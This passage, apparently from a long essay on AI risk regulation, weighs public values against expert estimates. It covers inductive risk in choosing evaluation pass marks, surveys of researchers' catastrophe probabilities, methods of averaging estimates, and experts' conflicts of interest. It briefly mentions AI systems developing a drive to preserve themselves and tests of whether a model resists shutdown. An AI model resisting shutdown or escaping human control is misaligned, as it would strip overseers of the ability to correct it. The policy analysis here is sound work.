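Future people are harder to represent. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive today. Wales has a commissioner to protect the interests of future generations, and other countries could create similar posts, but future people can't remove an official who does the job badly. If humanity went extinct, these future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can lose anything by never being born. The case against the referendum doesn't depend on the answer, since the 8 billion people already alive have enough at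 stake.

A national vote could properly authorise a ban or a strict limit. Foreigners might lose some benefits, but their governments could still develop the technology or argue for a change of policy later. A vote could perhaps also authorise a risky project if another country were about to build something more dangerous and the project would lower the total risk. Outside such cases, a national vote could not authorise a substantial risk of extinction for the rest of the world. If the world never agreed to the risk, the project would have to stop. This would restrict people much less than the paralysis problem suggested, because they could still drive, heat their homes and use the AI systems that do not endanger everyone.

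## Whether values can be told apart from errors of fact

People may vote against a risky AI project because they think the risk is high or because they have a low tolerance for risk, and the vote alone is not enough to tell which. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders". The public would decide what matters, and experts would correct the public's mistakes. This only works if someone can tell which part of a person's demand is a value and which part is a mistake.

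### The 2006 exchange

In 2006 the Harvard Law Review published *Fear of Democracy*, a long critical review of the book. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School wrote the review with Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil. They argued that Sunstein had overlooked cultural cognition, people's tendency to form factual beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society.

The idea goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who placed people's outlooks on two scales, one from individualism to communitarianism and the other from hierarchy to equality. Someone who is both hierarchical and individualist will tend to doubt that factory pollution is dangerous, because strict rules would imply that business leaders are incompetent and that markets have failed. An egalitarian who already blames industry for injustice will readily believe that it is dangerous.

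Cultural cognition helps explain why beliefs about unrelated risks are correlated. Americans who doubt that human activity is warming the planet also tend to think nuclear power is safe and to oppose gun control. In a 2016 Pew survey, 15% of conservative Republicans and 79% of liberal Democrats said that humans were causing global warming. Neither side disagrees with scientists on every subject, though we would expect one to if it simply reasoned worse than the other.

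The reviewers concluded that officials who dismiss such fears as irrational correct errors but also cut the law off from people's ideas of how society should be. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) wrote that experts may know more about the size of a risk but have "no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express.

Kahan was less sure that the public should therefore get its way. He thought that some people want strict drug laws mainly to mark drug users as deviant, and that some supporters of gun control mainly object to what guns symbolise. A liberal state is not supposed to take sides in such disputes. He suggested that the best defence of cost-benefit analysis might be that its dry, technical language keeps them out of the law.

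Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, accepted that culture affects what people fear, but denied that this conflicted with his own explanation, bounded rationality, in which limits on time, attention and skill lead people to rely on mental shortcuts. He attributed most cultural differences to people taking cues from those around them and letting their moral and political commitments distort their judgments of fact, and he regarded both as forms of bounded rationality. On this view, a false belief that a factory is poisoning its neighbours is an error whatever values led someone to it, and a democracy need not act on it.

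In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, the final reply in the exchange, Kahan and Slovic (2006) denied that mental shortcuts explain cultural cognition. They held that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the beliefs that cultural cognition produces, but said only that the law should "sometimes" follow them. They also conceded that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

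After that concession, much of the dispute was about whether cultural cognition is a kind of careless thinking. If it is, people can be expected to abandon the resulting beliefs once they think harder, so officials who ignore those beliefs are anticipating what people would conclude. Officials can't justify ignoring them this way if careful thinkers are just as prone to cultural cognition.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

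In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, or skill at reasoning with numbers, then gave everyone a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. They told some people that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

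An example in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* shows why the task is hard:

| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

A smaller share of the cities in the top row had a rise in crime, but gun control looks harmful at first glance because 223 is by far the largest number. The top row has more than twice as many cities. Participants did not see the last column, so they had to think of comparing the shares themselves. Across all versions of the task, 59% gave the wrong answer.

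When the table was about skin cream, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When it was about guns, people were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their party. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the data supported their side than when it went against them. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points.

In this experiment, high numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 to 32 points when the data suited a person's politics, but by only 3 to 11 points when the data were unwelcome, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. This does not show that numerate people read unwelcome data worst, as people sometimes claim. Kahan and his co-authors think that numerate people accepted the obvious wrong answer when they liked it and checked the figures when they didn't. *Where is the motivation in motivated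 numeracy* (2024) objects that this explanation involves a motive to reason but no biased reasoning, because a partisan who checks an unwelcome answer and finds a real mistake has reasoned well.

This result, which seemed to count heavily against Sunstein, has not held up. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numeracy helped people equally whether or not the right answer was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was about 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This was the reverse of the earlier pattern, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024)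 reproduced the numeracy effect in 746 people who read data about immigration, but did not find that the most numerate were more polarised.

A smaller bias remained in the larger American study, where people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, found a similar bias in experiments on gun control. Its size was not linked to people's numeracy, and statistical training did not reduce it. Participants reached the right conclusion more often when they liked it, but did not find more valid reasons for it.

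This partly supports both sides of the 2006 exchange. Sunstein is right that politics leads people into plain mistakes about evidence, and people who are good with numbers make fewer mistakes overall. But skill and training do not remove the political bias, as Kahan and Slovic argue, so a regulator can't assume that better statistics teaching would bring the public round to the experts' view. This applies only to risks that have become political. Kahan and colleagues note that Americans are not divided over antibiotics or radiation from mobile phones, and that on such subjects people who understand science well generally follow the evidence.

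### What people would want if they knew the facts

The philosophers Andreas Christiansen and Bjørn Hallsson reviewed the debate in 2017 and found that the principle's two categories, values and blunders, do not cover everything a person thinks. Beliefs that are true, or that the evidence leaves open, are neither. A demand for regulation does not fit purely into either category, because it normally combines a risk estimate with a risk tolerance.

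They suggest a more exact version of the principle, in which policy should follow the preferences people would have if they knew the facts. They find this ideal attractive but see no reliable way to carry it out. An official may be able to show that a woman's belief about a pesticide is false but still not know what she would want if she held a true one. She might drop her demand for a ban or ask for warning labels.

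Cost-benefit analysis is one attempt to separate people's values from their factual errors, but Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that it succeeds. Its prices for safety come partly from wages for dangerous jobs, which may be a poor guide to how people feel about dangers they did not choose, and partly from surveys, which are subject to the same biases that Sunstein wants to keep out of policy. Analysts also tend to discard protest answers, in which someone refuses to name a price or names an absurd one. Some of these respondents may object to pricing safety at all, and that objection expresses a value.

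Regulators therefore let factual errors into policy if they follow the fears that people express, and shut out some of the public's values if they set those fears aside and rely on experts' calculations.

Christiansen and Hallsson also doubt that overruling a culturally grounded belief always overrides a value. A group might want to ban an industrial chemical because its members wrongly believe it causes cancer. If they would drop this demand once they learned the truth, a government that permits the chemical denies them nothing they would still want. If they would still want the ban, the government needs to know why. A general dislike of industry is a poor reason to ban something harmless. But if the chemical carries a small risk, and the group cares much more about health than about cheap goods, its demand reflects a low risk tolerance and deserves some weight.

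### One person's demand for an AI pause

The dilemma is easier to see with numbers. A teacher signs a petition to pause the development of more capable AI. Assume, unrealistically, that researchers have established that continuing would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. Her signature could have either of these explanations:

| | High estimate | Low tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe she believes in | 20% | 0.5% |
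| Highest chance she would tolerate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Wants a pause now | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a pause after accepting the 1% figure | No | Yes |

Someone may demand a pause in AI development because she overestimates the risk. A government that grants the pause is then acting on her mistake, and good evidence would change her mind. She may instead underestimate the risk but demand a pause because she tolerates little of it. Good evidence would then make her more insistent, and an official who dismissed her demand as probability neglect would be overriding a considered view about what chance of disaster is worth taking.

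A pollster could ask her for both figures, which would be much more useful than asking only whether she wants a pause. But her answers might be unreliable, because few people have a settled view on whether they would tolerate a 5% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Her two answers may also influence each other. If she distrusts technology companies, she may find a figure of 20% easy to believe. If she then learned that the true figure is 1%, she might decide that 1% is also too high. She could be making an excuse to keep a conclusion she likes, or she could be considering her tolerance for the first time, because at 20% the answer seemed obvious. An outsider would struggle to tell which explanation is right, and she might too.

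Nobody has actually established the 1% figure, and some insiders put the risk above 10%, so a layperson who says 20% may be wrong without having made an obvious mistake. Christiansen and Hallsson assume for most of their argument that scientists agree about the risk. But they say that when the evidence leaves several answers open, it is not the scientists' job to pick the one that policy will use, and public views may have a role in the choice.

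### Why expert estimates also involve values

Sunstein's principle also relies on experts to supply facts that are free of values. To keep science above the political conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers had tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists weigh evidence, as Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this was impossible. His argument has three steps:

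1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
2. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment.

Rudner argued that a factory inspector should demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

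In philosophy, inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas did much to revive the argument after 2000. *Inductive Risk* quotes her as saying that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". On her view, a scientist may ask for more evidence that a drug is safe because a mistake would kill people, but may not conclude that it is safe because patients need it.

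### Choosing a pass mark

AI evaluators face Rudner's problem whenever they use a test score to decide whether a model passes. For example, an evaluator might test whether models could help a novice make a biological weapon. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge, so models pass if they score below a cutoff. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 models take the test, 100 of them are dangerous, and the evaluator knows how often each possible cutoff would lead to a mistake.

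| A model passes if it scores below | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 360 |
| 50 | 5 | 135 |
| 70 | 20 | 27 |

No further testing would show which mark is correct. Lowering the mark from 70 to 50 stops 15 more dangerous models but holds back 108 more safe ones, which is worth doing if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 7 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Lowering it again to 30 stops only 4 more dangerous models and holds back another 225 safe ones, which is worth doing only if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 56 times as bad. An evaluator who picks 50, even just because it is a round number, is therefore treating the release of a dangerous model as between about 7 and 56 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

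The evaluator cannot learn the right ratio from technical training, because the ratio depends on how much a delay harms patients or businesses that would have used the model, and on how terrible an attack would be.

### Jeffrey's reply

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step of Rudner's argument, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey thought they should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. One of his reasons was that people use the same finding for different purposes. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict could suit both.

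This works well for the evaluator. Of the 1,000 models, 4 dangerous ones and 225 safe ones score between 30 and 50. If a new model scores 40, the evaluator can report a chance of about 1.7% that it is dangerous, instead of giving a verdict. The regulator then makes the value judgment where everyone can see it. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a wrongful delay will hold the model back, and one who thinks it is 10 times as bad will release it.

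Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1.7% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1.7%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This is not very convincing as a general claim about belief, because a person can be fairly unsure whether it will rain without first accepting a hypothesis about her own uncertainty.

The difficulty is greater for someone who has to write an official report. The 1.7% figure assumes that 100 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. If 200 were dangerous and the test's error rates were the same, the figure would be about 3.8%. A regulator who thinks a wrongful release is 40 times as bad as a wrongful delay would release the model at 1.7% and hold it back at 3.8%. If the evidence does not settle which number of dangerous models is right, a cautious evaluator may lean towards 200. *The Scientist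 qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for people in this position, partly because of the form in which advisers must communicate their results.

The evaluator could report both figures, with the assumption behind each. That answers the objection when only one or two assumptions matter, but a real evaluation involves hundreds of small decisions. For example, someone has to judge whether an answer that leaves out one step still counts as working instructions. Douglas found the same problem in research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, where pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. A researcher who worries more about missing a poison will tend to count doubtful tumours, and those counts go into the probability before anyone reports it.

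Definitions raise a similar problem. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) applies the argument from inductive risk to artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that social and political values should influence the definition because the choice could have large effects on society. "Permanent loss of human control" is also hard to define. Two experts who expect the same future could give different probabilities of losing control if only one of them counts relying on AI for every important decision as losing control.

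Jeffrey's reply therefore removes the largest value judgment, the decision about what to do, from the expert's work but leaves many smaller ones. How much these matter will vary from test to test, and evaluators can measure it by giving the same answers from a model to two teams of graders, telling one to treat every doubtful answer as dangerous and the other to treat it as harmless. If the estimates are 1.5% and 2%, a regulator can treat the figure as close to a plain fact. If they are 0.5% and 10%, the estimate depends heavily on the graders' caution, and the regulator should decide how cautious graders should be before anyone marks the test.

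## When the experts disagree

Experts on catastrophic AI risk often define it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some count only human extinction as "doom", while others include a permanent loss of power. Their estimates also differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. A regulator who wants to defer to experts has to decide which of them to follow, or how to combine their answers.

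### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Of about 20,000 people contacted who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, 2,778 took part. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of them said 5% or less, but enough gave very high figures to pull the mean to more than three times the median.

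Other wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. If many unworried researchers stayed away for the same reason, the results would be too high. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects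 of smarter-than-human machines.

People who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, which is a good answer to the charge that alarmed researchers were overrepresented in the sample. But some of them may have picked 5% because it sounds small. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates.

The question also did not specify what governments would do. A researcher might answer 1% because she expects strict regulation. A government that cited her answer as a reason not to regulate would be removing the reason her estimate was low.

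### Newer surveys and panels

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The paper presents this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. But the question measured people's priorities, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation that is already spreading. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that the results hide how uncertain and varied their views are. This objection is fair when a survey reports only the median, but less so when it reports the full set of answers.

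Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They thought 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody introduced new safeguards. They estimated the highest chance, 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and 12% for the same risk if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

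These numbers look much more alarming than those from 2023, but "catastrophe" here started at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, and much less about whether AI would do substantial harm.

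The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly questions a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
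|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who disagree only about the pace of progress could therefore give figures for this century that differ by a factor of five. The pace is in dispute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the panel's forecasts mostly implied much slower progress than that expected by the leaders of AI companies, who were warning that superintelligence was close.

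Medians also don't show the spread of opinion. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

None of these surveys included a question about a particular AI system. A regulator deciding whether to license one model needs to know how much that model would add to the danger, and she cannot work that out from an estimate for all AI over a century.

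### What separates alarmed experts from the rest

Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, to find out why experts disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

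People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

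Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from rejecting it. The evidence for that is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The link could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to study it. Participants' views hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technology. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

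A longer test also did little to bring people together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examine each other's reasons in April and May 2023. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups knew the arguments well by the end, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their remaining disagreement.

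### Nine experts and three averages

Suppose a regulator will license an AI system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 2%. She asks nine experts to estimate that chance. Four say 0.1%, three say 5% and two say 40%.

| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Tolerance of 2% | Tolerance of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Median | 5% | Refuse | License |
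| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | License | License |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. To find the geometric mean of the nine odds, the regulator multiplies them together and takes the ninth root, then converts the result back to a probability.

The mean is the right figure if exactly one expert has the correct theory and each is equally likely to be that person. However, the two experts who said 40% account for 84% of it. The median is not swayed by extreme answers, but it would still be 5% if those two experts had said 6%. The geometric mean of the odds responds properly to new evidence, because if all nine experts double their odds, the combined odds double too. But if one expert says the chance is exactly zero, the combined figure is zero, however worried the other eight are.

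When estimates are close, the method of combining them hardly matters. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) took the geometric mean of six members' probabilities for a natural pandemic, which ranged from 10% to 30%, and got 22%. An ordinary mean would have given 23%. The method matters more for the nine experts, whose highest estimate is 400 times the lowest.

For AI, the mean is probably the most defensible choice. The two clusters that Field describes look more like rival theories than slightly different readings of the same evidence. If one of the two theories is right, a regulator should not let the more reassuring one offset most of the risk implied by the other. But the mean gives each expert an equal chance of being right, which is itself a guess.

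Statisticians can explain these properties and check which method has worked best on questions that now have answers, but they can't check it on a catastrophe that has never happened. The method also determines how much a worried minority counts, which is partly a question of value. A legislature, or a regulator who answers to one, should therefore choose the method with statisticians' advice before anyone sees the estimates. An official who saw them first could decide whether to license the system just by picking an average. Publishing all nine figures would let outsiders check how much the choice of method affected the result.

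### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can matter as much as the method used to average their estimates. If the regulator invites two more experts who say 0.1%, the median falls from 5% to 0.1%. If she instead invites two more who say 40%, the geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.6% to 3.0%, and she refuses the licence whichever method she uses.

The surveys drew up their lists in quite different ways:

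| Survey | Who qualified | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% |
| Field | People with a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year's work in machine learning | About 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of recent AI-related preprints | About 4% |
| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI risk | 20% of those invited or nominated; others put themselves forward |

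Many people on a list of machine-learning researchers have never studied how AI might cause a disaster. Specialists in AI risk have, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a study like theirs may be more worried than their peers.

Another option is to ask superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Hadshar describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, so their record may not carry over to forecasts about a new technology over a century. But in 2026 their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was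 70%, slightly above the experts' 62%. As in the Delphi study, people disagreed much more about the worst outcomes.

No group has all the relevant knowledge, so a regulator should consult different experts on different questions. She could ask machine-learning researchers how a system is likely to behave, ask security specialists who might misuse it, and ask good forecasters to turn the answers into a probability. She would still have to choose people for each task, but they would at least be answering questions they know something about.

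### Acting without an agreed probability

Some people would say that the nine experts should not have given numbers. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. In Knightian uncertainty, as later writers use the term, we can describe the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Sunstein relied heavily on estimates in his earlier work on regulation, but he accepts that such uncertainty sometimes exists. He doubts that anyone has good grounds for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

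He thinks complete uncertainty is rare. More often, regulators know that a probability lies within some range but not where. The nine experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 40%, and two assumptions that seem equally neutral give different averages for that range. Treating every figure as equally likely gives about 20%, while treating every tenfold step as equally likely gives about 7%. So a regulator cannot avoid choosing an assumption by claiming to be neutral.

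Maximin is a rule for deciding without probabilities by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson applies it to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024). He argues that governments have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change, and that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, the share who did so was a majority only at the top of its range, 51.4%, and the median answer to most versions of the question was 5%. But his argument does not depend on a majority, because it requires only a credible threat.

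*AI Snake Oil* argues that extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its probability. Tokson replies that people can estimate the probability of each step, such as developers building AI more capable than humans, the AI pursuing the wrong goals, and the AI then wiping us out, and multiply the results. This is a sensible way to find out where experts disagree, but it can leave their final estimates differing by a larger factor than their estimates for each step. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance gets 12.5%, while someone who gives each 10% gets 0.1%.

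The main problem with maximin is that precautions have worst cases too. If one country bans advanced AI, a developer with weaker safeguards may build it elsewhere. If every country bans it, humanity may lack a treatment for some future plague. If permitting AI and banning it could both conceivably lead to extinction, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would consider only realistic threats, which helps, but deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough judgment of probability.

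Sunstein also draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made most sense when people care little about what they would give up by following it. AI hardly meets that condition, since it might bring large gains in health and income. A country that applied maximin to every uncertain catastrophe could also have nothing left to spend on dangers that are less terrible but far more likely. Sunstein still concludes that strong precautions can be reasonable when the worst outcome of going ahead is much worse than the worst outcome of holding back, and when holding back does not mean giving up too much. That view supports testing models before release and protecting them from theft much more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

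A regulator can also try to make decisions she can reverse, such as licensing the system for six months, or for a few thousand supervised users, and then reviewing it. If she refuses a licence this year, she can usually grant it next year, but she cannot undo a catastrophe. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because some patients may die before a treatment arrives. And waiting makes sense only if she will learn something in the meantime. The participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about 1 percentage point.

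The remaining option is to treat the choice as political. Experts would say which estimates the evidence allows, and elected representatives would decide which of these to plan for. Politicians might pick the most convenient figure, so they should have to give their reasons and state their risk tolerance separately.

### Whether disagreement strengthens the public's claim

When AI experts disagree about a risk, more of the decision depends on how cautious to be, and experts have no special authority over that. Their disagreement does not make an opinion poll a good source of risk estimates. Similarly, when two heart surgeons disagree about how dangerous an operation is, their patient does not become a better judge of the danger than either of them. She still makes the decision, because someone has to act without an agreed figure and her life is at stake.

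Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own results. They describe disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could settle it, and disagreement about who is responsible for reducing the risk as largely a matter of values. Researchers should keep testing whether a model will resist being switched off, because that is a factual question. But whether two worried experts out of nine are enough to stop a project is a question of values, and more testing may not answer it for many years.

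*AI Snake Oil* draws the opposite lesson from disagreement, arguing that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a developer who releases a powerful system also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and the people it endangers can reasonably reject that belief too. If the experts cannot settle the matter, neither side can claim that its answer is neutral.

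When experts disagree, the public, acting through its representatives, has a stronger claim to choose among their estimates than it would if they agreed. That claim does not extend to using a figure that none of the evidence supports.

The experts' disagreement affects the decision only when the risk limit falls between their lowest and highest estimates. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the system would be too risky by all nine experts' estimates, because even the four least worried put the chance at 1 in 1,000. If the limit were 50%, the system would be acceptable by all nine estimates. A government should therefore set its risk tolerance first, since it may then not need to know which experts are right.

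## When the experts have interests at stake

A government that has set its risk tolerance may still need to decide which experts' estimates to trust. Many of those experts have money, jobs or influence that depend on what the government decides.

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that could bias someone's judgment, such as owning shares in a company whose product she has to assess. It does not prove that her judgment is biased. A researcher with no money at stake can also be badly biased, perhaps because she has defended the same theory for twenty years.

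### What AI experts may gain or lose

People often assume that money leads experts to play down danger. In AI, interests pull both ways, sometimes for the same person.

| Expert | Reasons to play down the risk | Reasons to play it up |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' executives and staff | Salaries and shares that depend on releasing models; fear of lawsuits | Rules that burden rivals; a reputation for powerful products |
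| University researchers | Company grants, computing power and job offers | Grants from donors who worry about catastrophe; public attention |
| Safety organisations | Access to companies' unreleased models | Donations and influence, which grow with public concern |
| Investors, including some officials | The value of the AI companies they own | Stakes in companies that strict rules would favour |
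| Authors and commentators | Sales of books that debunk AI | Sales of books that predict disaster |

Donors can have mixed interests too. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has paid for a large share of AI safety research through his foundation and was also an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher who depends on such a donor might hesitate both to call the danger small and to criticize Anthropic.

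It is just as hard to tell how legal liability biases what companies say about risk. If a company tells Congress that its model could help terrorists, and the model later does, the victims' lawyers will quote the testimony. But a company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving out a serious risk. The warning about "existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's prospectus therefore gave the company some legal protection, and its lawyers might have wanted it there even if they thought the chance was tiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that what Anthropic told investors in the filing differed from its other rhetoric. A regulator could usefully compare the two.

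### Testimony to Congress

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. When a senator asked about his pay, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had invested in several companies that did business with it. At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells AI tools to businesses, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Each proposal suited the witness's company, though both witnesses may have been sincere.

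Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee that July and warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. Two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified beside him and also called for strict regulation. Neither ran an AI company, so their support was stronger evidence than another executive's. They still had reputations to protect, and Russell had written a book about the danger.

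Altman's position has since moved twice. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 he was arguing for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Washington was much keener on regulation in 2023 than in early 2025, so he may have told each audience what it wanted to hear. He may instead have changed his mind as the technology changed, and his testimony alone isn't enough to tell which.

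Congress requires witnesses to disclose little about their interests. The House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and disclose any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they received in the past three years and that relate to the hearing. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

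The House rule requires a professor to disclose a $50,000 federal grant for AI safety research. An engineer who is not an officer of her company does not have to disclose $5 million in its shares, although her CV will show where she works. A think tank researcher does not have to name the private donors who pay her salary. The rule mainly reveals financial ties to governments, while the most important conflicts in AI involve companies and foundations.

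### What companies lobby for

An executive can also call for strict rules in testimony while the company's lobbyists oppose each specific proposal. A month after Altman's first hearing, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, arguing that the federal government should regulate instead.

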